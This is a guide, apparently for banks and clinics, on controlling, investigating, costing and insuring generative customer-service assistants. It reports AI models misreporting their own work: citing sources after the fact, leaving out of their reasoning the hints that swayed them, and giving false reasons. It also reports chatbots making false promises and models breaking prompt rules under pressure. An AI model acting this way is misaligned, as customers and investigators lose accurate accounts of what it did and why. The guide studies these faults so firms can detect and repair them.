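A bank often buys its assistant from a company that in turn rents a model from another. The bank can approve changes only if both companies have to tell it about them. Its contract with the assistant's supplier should:

- state the exact version of each part, and require written approval for new features as well as new models
- set a notice period long enough for the bank's tests and gradual release
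- let the bank test the new version while customers stay on the old one
- require the supplier to pass on notices from the model company, including retirement dates
- allow urgent security fixes without prior approval, if the supplier reports them the same day

The contract should also state that the bank's failure to reply does not count as approval. A supplier could add a generative feature under a clause that merely permits "upgrades" and reasonably believe that it had the bank's consent.

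The section on suppliers in federal guidance on model risk would suit this situation. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe validating a supplier's product, either in-house or through an outside party, as an important part of managing model risk. They say a bank should understand the product's design, development data and performance, keep checking that it remains accurate and fit for purpose, and document and justify any customisation. They also accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, in which case the bank might limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

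None of this formally applies to a generative assistant, because the guidance excludes generative AI (see "Find out what evidence regulators ask for"). A bank can still use the method for its own controls. The method also helps in negotiations, because a supplier that already supports validation of its credit models will find it hard to argue that the same requests are unreasonable for a chatbot.

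### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Makers of medical devices in the US can get some future changes authorised along with the product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that covers the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the agency recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications, each described specifically.

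For an assistant that advises patients on symptoms, a plan might allow the maker to adopt a newer version of the same model if it refers the patient to urgent care in all 2,000 chest-pain cases and does no worse than the old version on 3,000 others. A plan to edit scripted replies would not have covered a generative feature like Tessa's, because the feature could produce replies that the plan did not describe.

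The FDA wrote in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a discussion document for its advisory committee, that such plans "may be particularly useful" for adaptive algorithms, including generative AI. It would look at how specific the modifications are, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the maker will monitor performance and tell users about changes.

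A plan depends on the maker knowing when a change happens, and the maker may not know. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that design changes trigger new verification under the FDA's quality rules, but that a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct modification. The company behind the underlying model may also change it. Innolitics reports that an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 devotes a separate question to such changes, and suggests retesting a modified device on the benchmarks it passed before release.

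FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also raises the idea of a confidential file in which model developers could give the agency information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would be voluntary and that device makers would still have to prove their products were safe and effective. Innolitics notes that the paper concedes developers have limited incentive to disclose. The paper proposes no policy changes. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

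UK law doesn't yet provide formally for these plans, although the MHRA supports their use. Participants in its workshop thought a change should not qualify if the maker can't monitor its effects adequately. On that view, a plan suits a product if the model version is fixed and the maker re-tests the product before every switch, but not if the supplier can replace the model without notice.

Innolitics would go further and accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, because a study tests only one version, which may be months old by launch. The firm sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, but its point about old versions is sound, as the fate of Woebot's model shows. Lenz observes that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice. Monitoring works well for frequent, minor errors, which a maker can find and correct quickly, but it is a poor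 substitute for testing when errors are rare and serious, because it detects advice like Tessa's only after a patient has received it.

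## Investigate a wrong answer and put it right

When an answer is wrong, the bank has to find the cause, find every other customer who received the same answer, and repair the fault. With a scripted bot, an investigator can do all three starting from one copy of the faulty reply. The investigator searches the script for the sentence and finds the node (the point in the decision tree) that contains it. The log lists everyone who reached that node, and an edit removes the sentence permanently.

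A generative assistant has no single node that contains the wrong answer. The customer with the £42 payment read "You have 13 months from the date of your statement". Another customer may have read "count 13 months from your December bill", and a third may have received a long, mostly correct reply with the same mistake in its last line. After a repair, the model can still produce the mistake in new wording.

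A script makes an investigation easy, but the firm still has to carry it out. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5671811*, a Barclays customer complained about a mistake in a script that customers heard by phone when they opened certain products. He noticed it during a call in January 2025, said the script had been wrong for ten years, and asked how many customers had heard it. Barclays agreed that the script was wrong and promised to amend it, but didn't answer his question. The ombudsman could not consider other customers without their consent, and awarded him nothing because the script hadn't misled him.

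Finding those customers is therefore up to the bank, or to the regulator if the bank doesn't. Under the FCA's complaint-handling rules, firms that discover a recurring problem should consider customers who may have lost out without complaining.

### Find the cause

The investigator starts with the logged prompt and tool results (see "Keep a record that can settle a dispute"). If the search returned only the page about statement errors, the search probably caused the mistake. If a tool returned the wrong debit date, the fault lies in that tool. These causes are outside the model, and an engineer can trace them much as they would trace a fault in a script.

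The case is harder when, as in the example, the prompt contained both the correct paragraph about debit cards and the one about statement errors, and the model mixed them up. The investigator can look at the passages the assistant cited, rerun the prompt with one input changed, read the model's reasoning, or examine its internal calculations.

### What a citation proves

A citation can support a sentence without being its source. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can write an answer it learned in training, then scan the retrieved passages and cite one that fits. Suppose an EU bank's assistant learned the 13-month limit in training and cites the bank's policy for it. If the bank changes the policy to 18 months, the assistant may still write "13" and link to the new page.

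Many citations don't support their sentences. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of cited statements, and another in which up to 90% of medical responses lacked full support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 benchmark in which even the best models lacked complete support half the time on one set of questions. The models in these audits are older than those a bank would use now, and a bank's own policy pages are easier to search than the web. Even so, these figures are a reason for an investigator to open the link. Customers may not open it, since more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not they support it, according to findings cited in *Verified Misguidance*.

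The same review of reference errors reports a 2024 estimate that models attached up to 57% of citations after the fact. Wallat and colleagues, who drew the distinction between correct and faithful citations, tested for this by planting text among the passages. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats their test with a control the original lacked, so the 57% is best treated as provisional.

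Software can check whether sources support an assistant's claims across thousands of answers, but the results depend on the checker. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a threshold that caught 90% of easy errors caught only 37% of harder ones that people had labelled. Giving the checker only the start of each passage raised the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold, because the support often came later. A bank that checks answers against only the first paragraph of each policy would wrongly count many supported answers as errors.

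### Change one input and run it again

An experiment usually gives the best evidence of cause. In the earlier replay of the disputed prompt, 14 of 200 replies wrongly counted the deadline from the statement date. Suppose the investigator now replaces the paragraph about statement errors with a neutral one of similar length, changes nothing else, and gets no wrong deadlines in another 200 replies. If the paragraph made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of all 14 errors falling in the first batch, so the paragraph almost certainly contributed to the mistake.

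Getting a correct reply in a single replay without the paragraph doesn't show that the paragraph caused the error, even with deterministic inference. Changing the prompt in effect draws a new reply, and 93% of replies were correct anyway.

An error can also have more than one cause. Removing the debit-card paragraph might stop the error too, because the model needs both paragraphs to mix them up. But if the same mistake appeared in a help page and in the standing instructions, removing only one would not stop the error, because the other would be enough to cause it. The investigator therefore has to test combinations whenever the log shows two plausible causes.

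*Thought Branches* (2025) applies this idea within a single answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. The researchers restart a model from different points in that reasoning to find where a misleading hint shifts its final answers. The hint might produce one badly wrong step, or a slight bias that builds up over many. In the card example, the wrong deadline might appear in 7% of replies when the model starts afresh, but in 80% once it has written "the period runs from the statement". An investigator would then know to examine that step. The method requires access to the reasoning and a way to restart it partway through, and suppliers of hosted models often provide neither.

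### Ask the model why

If a complaints handler asks the assistant why it gave that deadline, the model will produce a plausible explanation based on the transcript, because it has no record of the original calculation. It could explain a reply written by a person in the same way.

Reasoning that the model wrote before the original reply is better evidence, but it can also leave out what mattered. To measure this, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and select the cases where the hint influenced the answer. They then check whether the model's text mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 such cases from models with downloadable weights, and compares the reasoning with the visible answer:

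| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An investigator who had only the answers would find the hint in about a third of cases. With the reasoning as well, the share rises to 88%, so a bank should log the reasoning if its supplier allows it. The 88% may be too high, because it comes from a search for keywords connected with the hint, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it relied on it.

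*Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the scoring. Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases according to one automatic classifier and 82.6% according to another. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that exploit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. In every family, models were also less likely to acknowledge in their reasoning hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules.

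This is a particular problem in customer service, because customers often state their own mistaken beliefs. If the customer had asked, "It's 13 months from my statement, isn't it?", his question could have caused the wrong answer without appearing in the model's reasoning. The investigator can still test for that by removing those words and running the prompt again.

### Look inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. In one common method, they run the model with and without a suspect paragraph, then copy some of these numbers from the first run into the second. If copying the numbers from one part of the model makes the wrong deadline appear, that part helped to carry the paragraph's effect through to the answer.

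People commonly assume, without checking, that the document a model cites influenced its statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses interpretability to study how models produce citations, and presents this as a step towards solving that problem. Such research aims to explain how models cite in general, and more work would be needed to establish why a customer received a particular sentence.

The tools also need the model's weights, so a bank that rents a hosted model would have to ask the supplier to run the tools. For a dispute over £42, running 400 replays is cheaper and much easier to explain to an ombudsman.

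### When the law requires reasons

For most chat replies, no law requires a bank to explain why its software produced particular wording. A UK firm that rejects a complaint must give reasons, but these come from whoever decided the complaint. The problem is more serious when software makes or helps make a decision that the firm must explain.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB concluded in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this duty applies even when a lender's algorithms are too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, but that removed only the agency's interpretation. The Act remains in force, so a lender would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission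 to refuse people without knowing why.

A traditional scorecard makes the reasons for a decision easy to find because each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts a known number of points. Suppose an applicant needs 620 points and gets 590, after losing 45 for missed payments and 10 for a recent change of address. Code can identify the missed payments as the main reason.

If a language model reads the application instead and writes "declined because income is too low", the lender has a specific reason, but it may not be the true one. In the hint experiments, two-thirds of visible answers left out something that had influenced them. The lender could rerun the application to check the reason, first with a higher income, then with no missed payments, and so on, but it would need many runs for every refusal.

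An assistant can also give a false reason for a decision that it didn't make. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of missed payments, but the assistant guesses that the customer's income was too low. The customer may spend a year earning more and then be refused again because of the missed payments. The bank should therefore leave the decision to a system whose reasons it can calculate, and use code to send the customer the recorded reasons in approved wording.

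EU and UK data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that software makes without human involvement. A model's plausible account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of that logic too.

### Find the other customers

Fixed rules can harm many customers before anyone notices. Joanna Sims, who leads work on systemic issues at the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, told insurers that a single error in a logic rule, document template or claim status field can produce hundreds of wrong outcomes (Insurance News, *Claims automation can be 'risk multiplier'*). She recommended that they routinely compare outcomes with what the policy is meant to promise. An insurer that finds such an error can at least list the affected claims, because they all went through the same rule or template.

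A generative assistant can word the same answer differently for each customer, so the bank has to search by meaning. A keyword search for "statement" would miss the customer who read "bill", and would return many people who only wanted a copy of their bank statement. Another language model can do this search much better, which is the best argument that generative assistants may be easier to investigate than the call centres they replace.

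Suppose 2,000 customers asked about the deadline while the fault was live, and 140 of them got the wrong starting date. A judge model that catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones would find 126 of the 140 and raise 93 false alarms. At two minutes each, staff could read all 219 flagged conversations in just over seven hours. A call centre that reviewed a random 2% of its calls would expect to find about three of the 140.

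False alarms also do less harm here than in a live guardrail, because no customer is waiting for a reply. Even at the judge's error rates on TRIVIA+, staff would have about 650 conversations to read, which is roughly three days' work for one person.

The comparison is a little unfair to call centres, since a bank that records every call can transcribe and search the recordings too. The advantage comes from having a full written record and an inexpensive way to read it. A scripted bot also keeps a full record, and searching its log by node finds every customer who was given the wrong answer.

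The judge in this example would miss 14 customers. To estimate that number, staff could read 300 of the 1,781 conversations that it didn't flag. If they found two wrong deadlines, the best estimate for the whole group would be about 12, although anything from 2 to about 40 would be plausible. If large sums are at stake, the bank should have people read all 1,781 conversations.

Starting from the harm is often quicker. The claims system lists everyone whose refund the bank refused for late reporting, and code can select those who had asked the assistant about the deadline. If there are 60 such customers, staff can read the conversations themselves instead of relying on a judge. This approach misses any customer who never made a claim because the assistant wrongly told them the deadline had passed.

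### Decide what each customer is owed

Customers who received the same wrong answer may need different remedies. Those whose real deadline hasn't passed are the most urgent, because a prompt correction can still prevent the loss. Customers who reported late because of the answer should get the refund they would otherwise have received. Those who reported in time have probably lost nothing, and in the Barclays decision the ombudsman ordered no compensation for an error the customer had spotted immediately.

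It can be hard to prove that a customer relied on a wrong answer, but the timing of the report can help. The customer with the £42 payment reported it two days before the false deadline and 22 days after the real one, which suggests that he relied on the date the assistant had given him. The bank would have less reason to pay someone who reported eight months after both dates.

### Repair the fault

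The quickest repair is to add a line to the assistant's standing instructions, such as "Never count a reporting deadline from the statement date." This may help, but the model may still break the rule. In Ahn and Kim's test, a model broke rules that were only in its prompt in all 30 attempts to make it do so. A broad instruction can also make correct answers wrong. If the same assistant serves American customers, the new line would conflict with the US rule on debit cards, under which the 60 days run from the date the bank sends the statement.

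The bank should rerun the disputed prompt after the change. If wrong deadlines fall from 14 in 200 to two in 200, the instruction has reduced the fault but not removed it. Customers will word the question differently, so even if wrong deadlines fall to zero, the bank should also test questions that state the wrong rule and ask the assistant to confirm it.

Fixing the cause is more dependable. If the experiment showed that the paragraph about statement errors was responsible, the bank could stop the search program from returning it for questions about unrecognised payments. It could also rewrite the paragraph to state which claims it covers. Either change would help only if the experiment had identified the right paragraph.

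The best way to correct a wrong deadline is still to have code insert the date and the approved sentence. The bank also has to stop the model from adding a second, wrong date afterwards.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have so far focused more on what a chatbot told the customer than on why. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after a grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot had told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

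Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

The tribunal found every element of Moffatt's claim for negligent misrepresentation: a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a bank whose assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline could expect the same response if it argues that the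 correct one was on its help page.

The main evidence was a screenshot Moffatt had kept. An Air Canada representative had also admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, but the tribunal had no evidence that the employee had discussed claims made after travel. The chat therefore left a better record than the call.

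Air Canada relied on its contract terms without supplying the relevant text, and the tribunal rejected that defence. The airline also gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before most companies had adopted generative AI, and the airline said it had noted the issue so that it could update the bot. The reply may well have been prewritten, but the tribunal's reasoning applies to generated replies too.

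### A German clinic's chatbot

In a more recent healthcare case, Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, used an AI chatbot on its website to schedule appointments and answer questions. The bot described the company's two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Both are doctors, but neither held those titles. A consumer organisation sued under Germany's law on unfair competition, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company.

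According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer advice organisation, the company's website had never described the directors as specialists, but it had advertised that some current or former employees were. The model may have attributed the employees' qualifications to the directors, much as the card assistant combined two correct paragraphs into a false sentence.

The court didn't need to settle that because, according to the law firm CMS, it held that the company would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. A firm therefore can't defend itself by proving that its documents were accurate, but it still needs to find the cause to stop the error.

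The company shut the chatbot down, but the court still ordered it to stop making the claims because it had given no formal undertaking to do so (Eckert, 2026, *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable*). A clinic with a scripted bot could comply with such an order by deleting a sentence, but if it relaunched a generative one, it would have to prevent the same claim in every wording. The judgment isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

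DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. The closest cases there allege that chatbots practised medicine or law without a licence. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so good logs give it more evidence to use.

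Other healthcare incidents, like Tessa's dieting advice, have become public through users' screenshots and ended without a ruling. Health conversations are private, and patients who follow poor advice may never connect it with its effects.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

A false promise, unlike a false fact, raises the question of whether the company must keep it. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a dispute over a home warranty, which resembles insurance for household equipment. Robert Brown asked Choice Home Warranty's online chat for the maximum payout of $3,000 towards a new air conditioner. He received a reply agreeing to the payout, and later messages assuring him that the payment was on its way.

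When no money came, Brown phoned the company. He says an employee told him that he had been talking to an AI system, which had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating". The company refused to pay, he says, but changed its mind after a television reporter contacted it. Brown had a copy of the chat, so nobody had to reconstruct what the bot had promised. No regulator investigated, but the head of Utah's consumer protection division told KSL that a company is ultimately responsible for what its representatives say, and that a robot can usually count as one.

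A Chinese court reached the opposite result about a general-purpose assistant. According to Sixth Tone, in June 2025 a man named Liang asked the assistant about a university, and it invented a campus. When he proved it wrong, it offered to compensate him and suggested that he sue. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the AI can't make legally binding promises and that its developer hadn't authorised it to make any. Gowling WLG reports that the court applied a fault-based standard and that the January 2026 judgment is final because neither side appealed.

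Both the Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. Air Canada was therefore responsible for its chatbot's misleading statement about its own fares, while the developer in the Chinese case was not bound by its chatbot's promise. A bank's position is closer to Air Canada's, because customers use its assistant to learn about the bank's own products. To avoid such disputes, the bank can use code to block any sentence that promises money unless a decision on file supports it.

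### Why banks and insurers have few public cases

There is no well-known ruling on a wrong answer from a bank's or insurer's own generative assistant. The Virgin Money chatbot that rebuked a customer for typing "virgin" wasn't generative, and the bank settled the matter with an apology. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in March, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led a claimant to breach a settlement. OpenAI runs that chatbot, so the case won't decide whether an insurer is responsible for its own assistant's answers.

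Firms' caution probably explains part of this, since many still limit generative assistants to simple questions or have staff review their suggestions. The sums also tend to be small. Paying a customer £42 costs a bank far less than defending its assistant in public, and a private settlement leaves no public record to cite. When a complaint does reach an ombudsman, the decision may depend on whether the customer was entitled to the money and not mention what kind of software replied.

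Contract terms may keep other disputes out of court. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that major US banks are changing their terms to make customers liable for mistaken transfers by AI assistants. A customer who lets an assistant move money may therefore find it harder to recover a loss than one who, like Moffatt, acted on false information. Customers who never learn that an answer was wrong don't complain, so the shortage of cases is poor evidence that these assistants rarely make mistakes.

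## Add up the cost

A firm can estimate the cost of most of these controls before it chooses a design. The budget below compares three designs for a US bank with one million customer conversations a year: a retrieval-template bot, an assistant that rewords approved text, and one that composes answers from documents under all the controls described so far.

### Prices and assumptions

Most of the prices come from two sellers' lists. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the model Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and the larger Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* gives prices for document searches, guardrails, searchable storage and a dedicated copy of a model. Big customers may negotiate discounts.

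The quantities, staff costs and compensation are assumptions that a bank should replace with its own figures. Each conversation has four customer messages and four replies, so one million conversations a year produce four million replies.

| Line | Price | Template bot | Rewords approved text | Composes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model use** | Anthropic's token prices; AWS, $1 per 1,000 searches | Small server, $2,000 (assumed) | Haiku 4.5; reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 per reply | Sonnet 5.5; reads 4,000 tokens and writes 300 per reply, with one search |
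| **Deterministic serving** | AWS, $0.05718 a minute per unit of capacity | Not needed | Model with 8 billion parameters, 2 units | Model with 70 billion parameters, 8 units |
| **Records, kept six years** | AWS, $5 per gigabyte a month | 5 kilobytes per conversation | 20 kilobytes | 80 kilobytes |
| **Release testing, six times a year** | Specialists at $60 an hour (assumed) | 20 hours per release | 50 hours | 150 hours, and 3,000 test conversations at $0.15 |
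| **Runtime checks** | AWS's guardrail prices; Anthropic's for a judge model | Word filters, which are free | Filters, support check, small judge | Filters, support check, logic check, larger judge |
| **Human review** | Reviewers at $30 an hour (assumed) | 30 seconds per reply | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| **Compensation** | $300 per customer, including handling (assumed) | 100 customers | 100 customers | 100 customers |

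Review takes longest for composed answers because the reviewer has to work out the correct answer first. We assume compensation is the same for all three designs because no published figures show which one costs customers more.

The price for deterministic serving is an estimate based on the price of running a dedicated copy of a model on AWS all year. AWS doesn't promise that such a copy will give identical answers, but a bank would pay about as much to rent similar hardware for its high-risk conversations, or more if the slowdown measured in "Reproduce an answer" meant it needed a second copy.

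AWS charges for runtime checks by the text unit, which is up to 1,000 characters. Filters for harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data together cost $0.40 per 1,000 units, or $3,200 for eight million short messages and replies. Checking composed answers against their sources costs another $3,600 if each check covers nine units, and one logic policy costs about $1,400. Using Sonnet 5.5 as the judge adds $28,000 if it reads 3,000 tokens and writes 100 for every reply. For reworded text, a Haiku judge that reads 500 tokens and writes 50 costs $3,000, and a two-unit support check costs $800.

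### What each design costs

| Line | Template bot | Rewords approved text | Composes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | $2,000 | $6,000 | $48,000 |
| Deterministic serving | $0 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Records | $2,000 | $7,000 | $29,000 |
| Release testing | $7,000 | $18,000 | $57,000 |
| Runtime checks | $0 | $7,000 | $36,000 |
| Human review of 1% of replies | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
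| Compensation | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **$51,000** | **$148,000** | **$480,000** |
| **Total with 10% reviewed** | **$141,000** | **$328,000** | **$840,000** |

At 1% review, deterministic serving costs half as much as the composing assistant. At 10%, human review costs $400,000 and is the largest line in all three budgets. For the composing assistant, human review equals the largest other line when people review 6% of replies. A bank can reach 1% without planning to, because a guardrail that wrongly stops 1.2% of replies would send about 48,000 correct replies to staff each year.

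The controls on the composing assistant cost over eight times as much as the model. A more expensive model would narrow the gap. Anthropic charges five times as much for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, so using Fable 5.1 would raise the cost of model use to $224,000.

Deterministic serving is the easiest large expense to cut. At these prices, replaying a disputed prompt 400 times costs about $5, so $240,000 would pay for about 50,000 disputes to be investigated this way. Most banks would do better to replay disputed cases and count the errors, unless they have promised someone to reproduce an answer exactly.

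The cost of release testing depends on how rare the bank wants failures to be. Showing that they occur in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 test conversations without a failure, which would cost $45,000 per release in model use. If the judge wrongly flagged 15% of them, having people read those at two minutes each would cost another $45,000. Six releases would cost $540,000, more than everything else in the budget combined.

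### What the firm and its customers gain

At 1% review, the composing assistant costs $429,000 more than the template bot. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes on a conversation, each conversation the assistant resolves alone saves $5. To break even, the assistant would have to resolve about 86,000 more conversations than the template bot, or 8.6% of the total. At 10% review, it would have to resolve about 140,000 more. The rewording design would need to resolve about 19,000 more than the template bot at 1% review and 37,000 more at 10%.

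Firms rarely make this comparison in their own figures. Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, said in February 2024 that its generative assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in its first month. It said customers resolved problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as with staff. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Because Klarna had an interest in the original claims, its later admission is more informative.

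A firm may also count a conversation as resolved when the customer gives up. In the loops that the CFPB described, some customers never reached an employee, and a firm that measures carelessly would count them as successes. A better measure is whether the customer contacts the bank again about the same problem within, say, a week.

Independent evidence is stronger for assistants that advise staff, who still decide what to send. In a study published in 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. Agents who received suggested replies from a generative model resolved about 15% more problems per hour. New agents gained most, and customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. If a staff conversation costs $5, a 15% gain would save about $650,000 per million conversations, before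 the cost of the tool.

Bank of America similarly claims that EricaAssist shortens calls by nearly a minute, but the bank is reporting on its own tool. At $30 an hour, that saves almost 50 cents a call.

It is less clear that customers like generated replies more. In the Woebot trial, the generative version understood people much better, but they were no more satisfied with it. Crosman (2026), in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?*, reports that experts think banks need to make their chatbots more credible. If customers phone the bank to check an instant answer, it saves them no time.

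### Costs outside the budget

The budget leaves out the cost of building the assistant and connecting it to the card and dispute systems. It also omits writing and updating approved text, which makes the template bot look cheaper than it is. Erica receives about 30 updates a day. If each took a specialist 15 minutes, they would cost about $164,000 a year, over three times the template bot's budget. Erica serves far more customers than the bank in this example, but a smaller library of approved text also needs lawyers and editors.

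One repeated fault could also cost far more than the compensation line allows for. If 1,000 customers lost $300 each because of the same false deadline, the bank would owe $300,000, plus the cost of finding those customers. Customers bear other losses themselves, such as a refund they lose and never complain about, or half an hour spent trying to get past a bot.

### Insurers are excluding AI errors

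Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this default coverage is ending, partly because AI can turn an isolated mistake into thousands of identical claims.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as any software that learned from training data and can produce "content or responses", such as text or images.

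A scripted bot falls outside this definition because nobody trained it. A classifier that only selects templates probably falls outside it too, though an insurer might argue over the word "responses". A large language model that selects templates is more likely to fall within it, because the model can generate text even if the bank never uses that ability. A bot that sends only approved wording could therefore lose some cover because of how it chooses a reply.

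These exclusions matter more to a clinic than to a bank. A lost refund is a purely financial loss, which general liability policies don't usually cover anyway, while advice that harms a patient causes bodily injury. The clinic should also check its malpractice policy.

A bank would normally claim for a wrong answer under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for those covering directors. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusion bars claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". This isn't limited to generative AI, so it could also apply to a template bot's classifier. The exclusion also bars claims about the firm's AI policies and procedures, so careful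 governance wouldn't restore the cover.

Nobody has published a count of how many insurers use such exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an executive at Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, said in July that he didn't know how many did. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge more instead. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could also lead to disputes.

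The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but Fenwick, a law firm that advises policyholders, describes the same problem. Its *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that separate policies may each exclude part of an AI loss, so that none covers all of it. It also says that insurers may narrow cover through definitions or application questions, without a clause labelled as an AI exclusion. A bank should therefore ask its insurer in writing which policy would pay in a specific case, such as when a customer loses a refund because of a deadline the AI generated.

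### Special cover for AI errors

Several companies now sell the cover that others exclude. In April 2025 Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched one that pays damages and legal costs for an AI system's mistakes only if the system performs worse than it did at the start. In Armilla's example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that the company reposted.

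An assistant that stayed at 95% accuracy would still give many wrong answers, and the policy as described wouldn't cover them. To claim after a decline in accuracy, the bank would need dated records of the assistant's initial and later accuracy. Release tests and regular human review provide this evidence, so cutting them from the budget could also weaken an insurance claim.

A broker quoted in the same article said a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might cover only $25,000 of AI losses, though the broker's firm sells Armilla's cover and so had a reason to stress the gap. That $25,000 would be less than the $30,000 budgeted for an ordinary year's compensation. Armilla says it raised its limit to $25 million per company in January 2026. Its joint product with the insurer Chaucer offers at least that much for AI and $10 million for cyber incidents, with rules for which policy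 pays, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*.

Testudo's planned terms, as Independent Agent describes them, fit the false deadline case better. They would cover a third party's financial loss from errors or misstatements in AI output, even if the AI's performance had not declined. The product is for firms using a supplier's generative AI, and excludes developers and vendors that modify a model to create their own system. A bank that trains its own model should ask whether it counts as a developer. The budget does not include premiums for any of these policies.

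### The closure of Woebot's app

The largest cost of a health assistant may be getting permission to sell it. Woebot Health closed its app on 30 June 2025, eight years after launch. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). The FDA had also not explained how developers should test products built on language models.

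Darcy said the requirements were already difficult before the company tried to add generative AI. The standard bot sent only messages from a set that conversation designers and mental health experts had approved, according to Harvard D3's *Woebot*. Woebot therefore still faced the expense of showing that a treatment works, even with approved wording.

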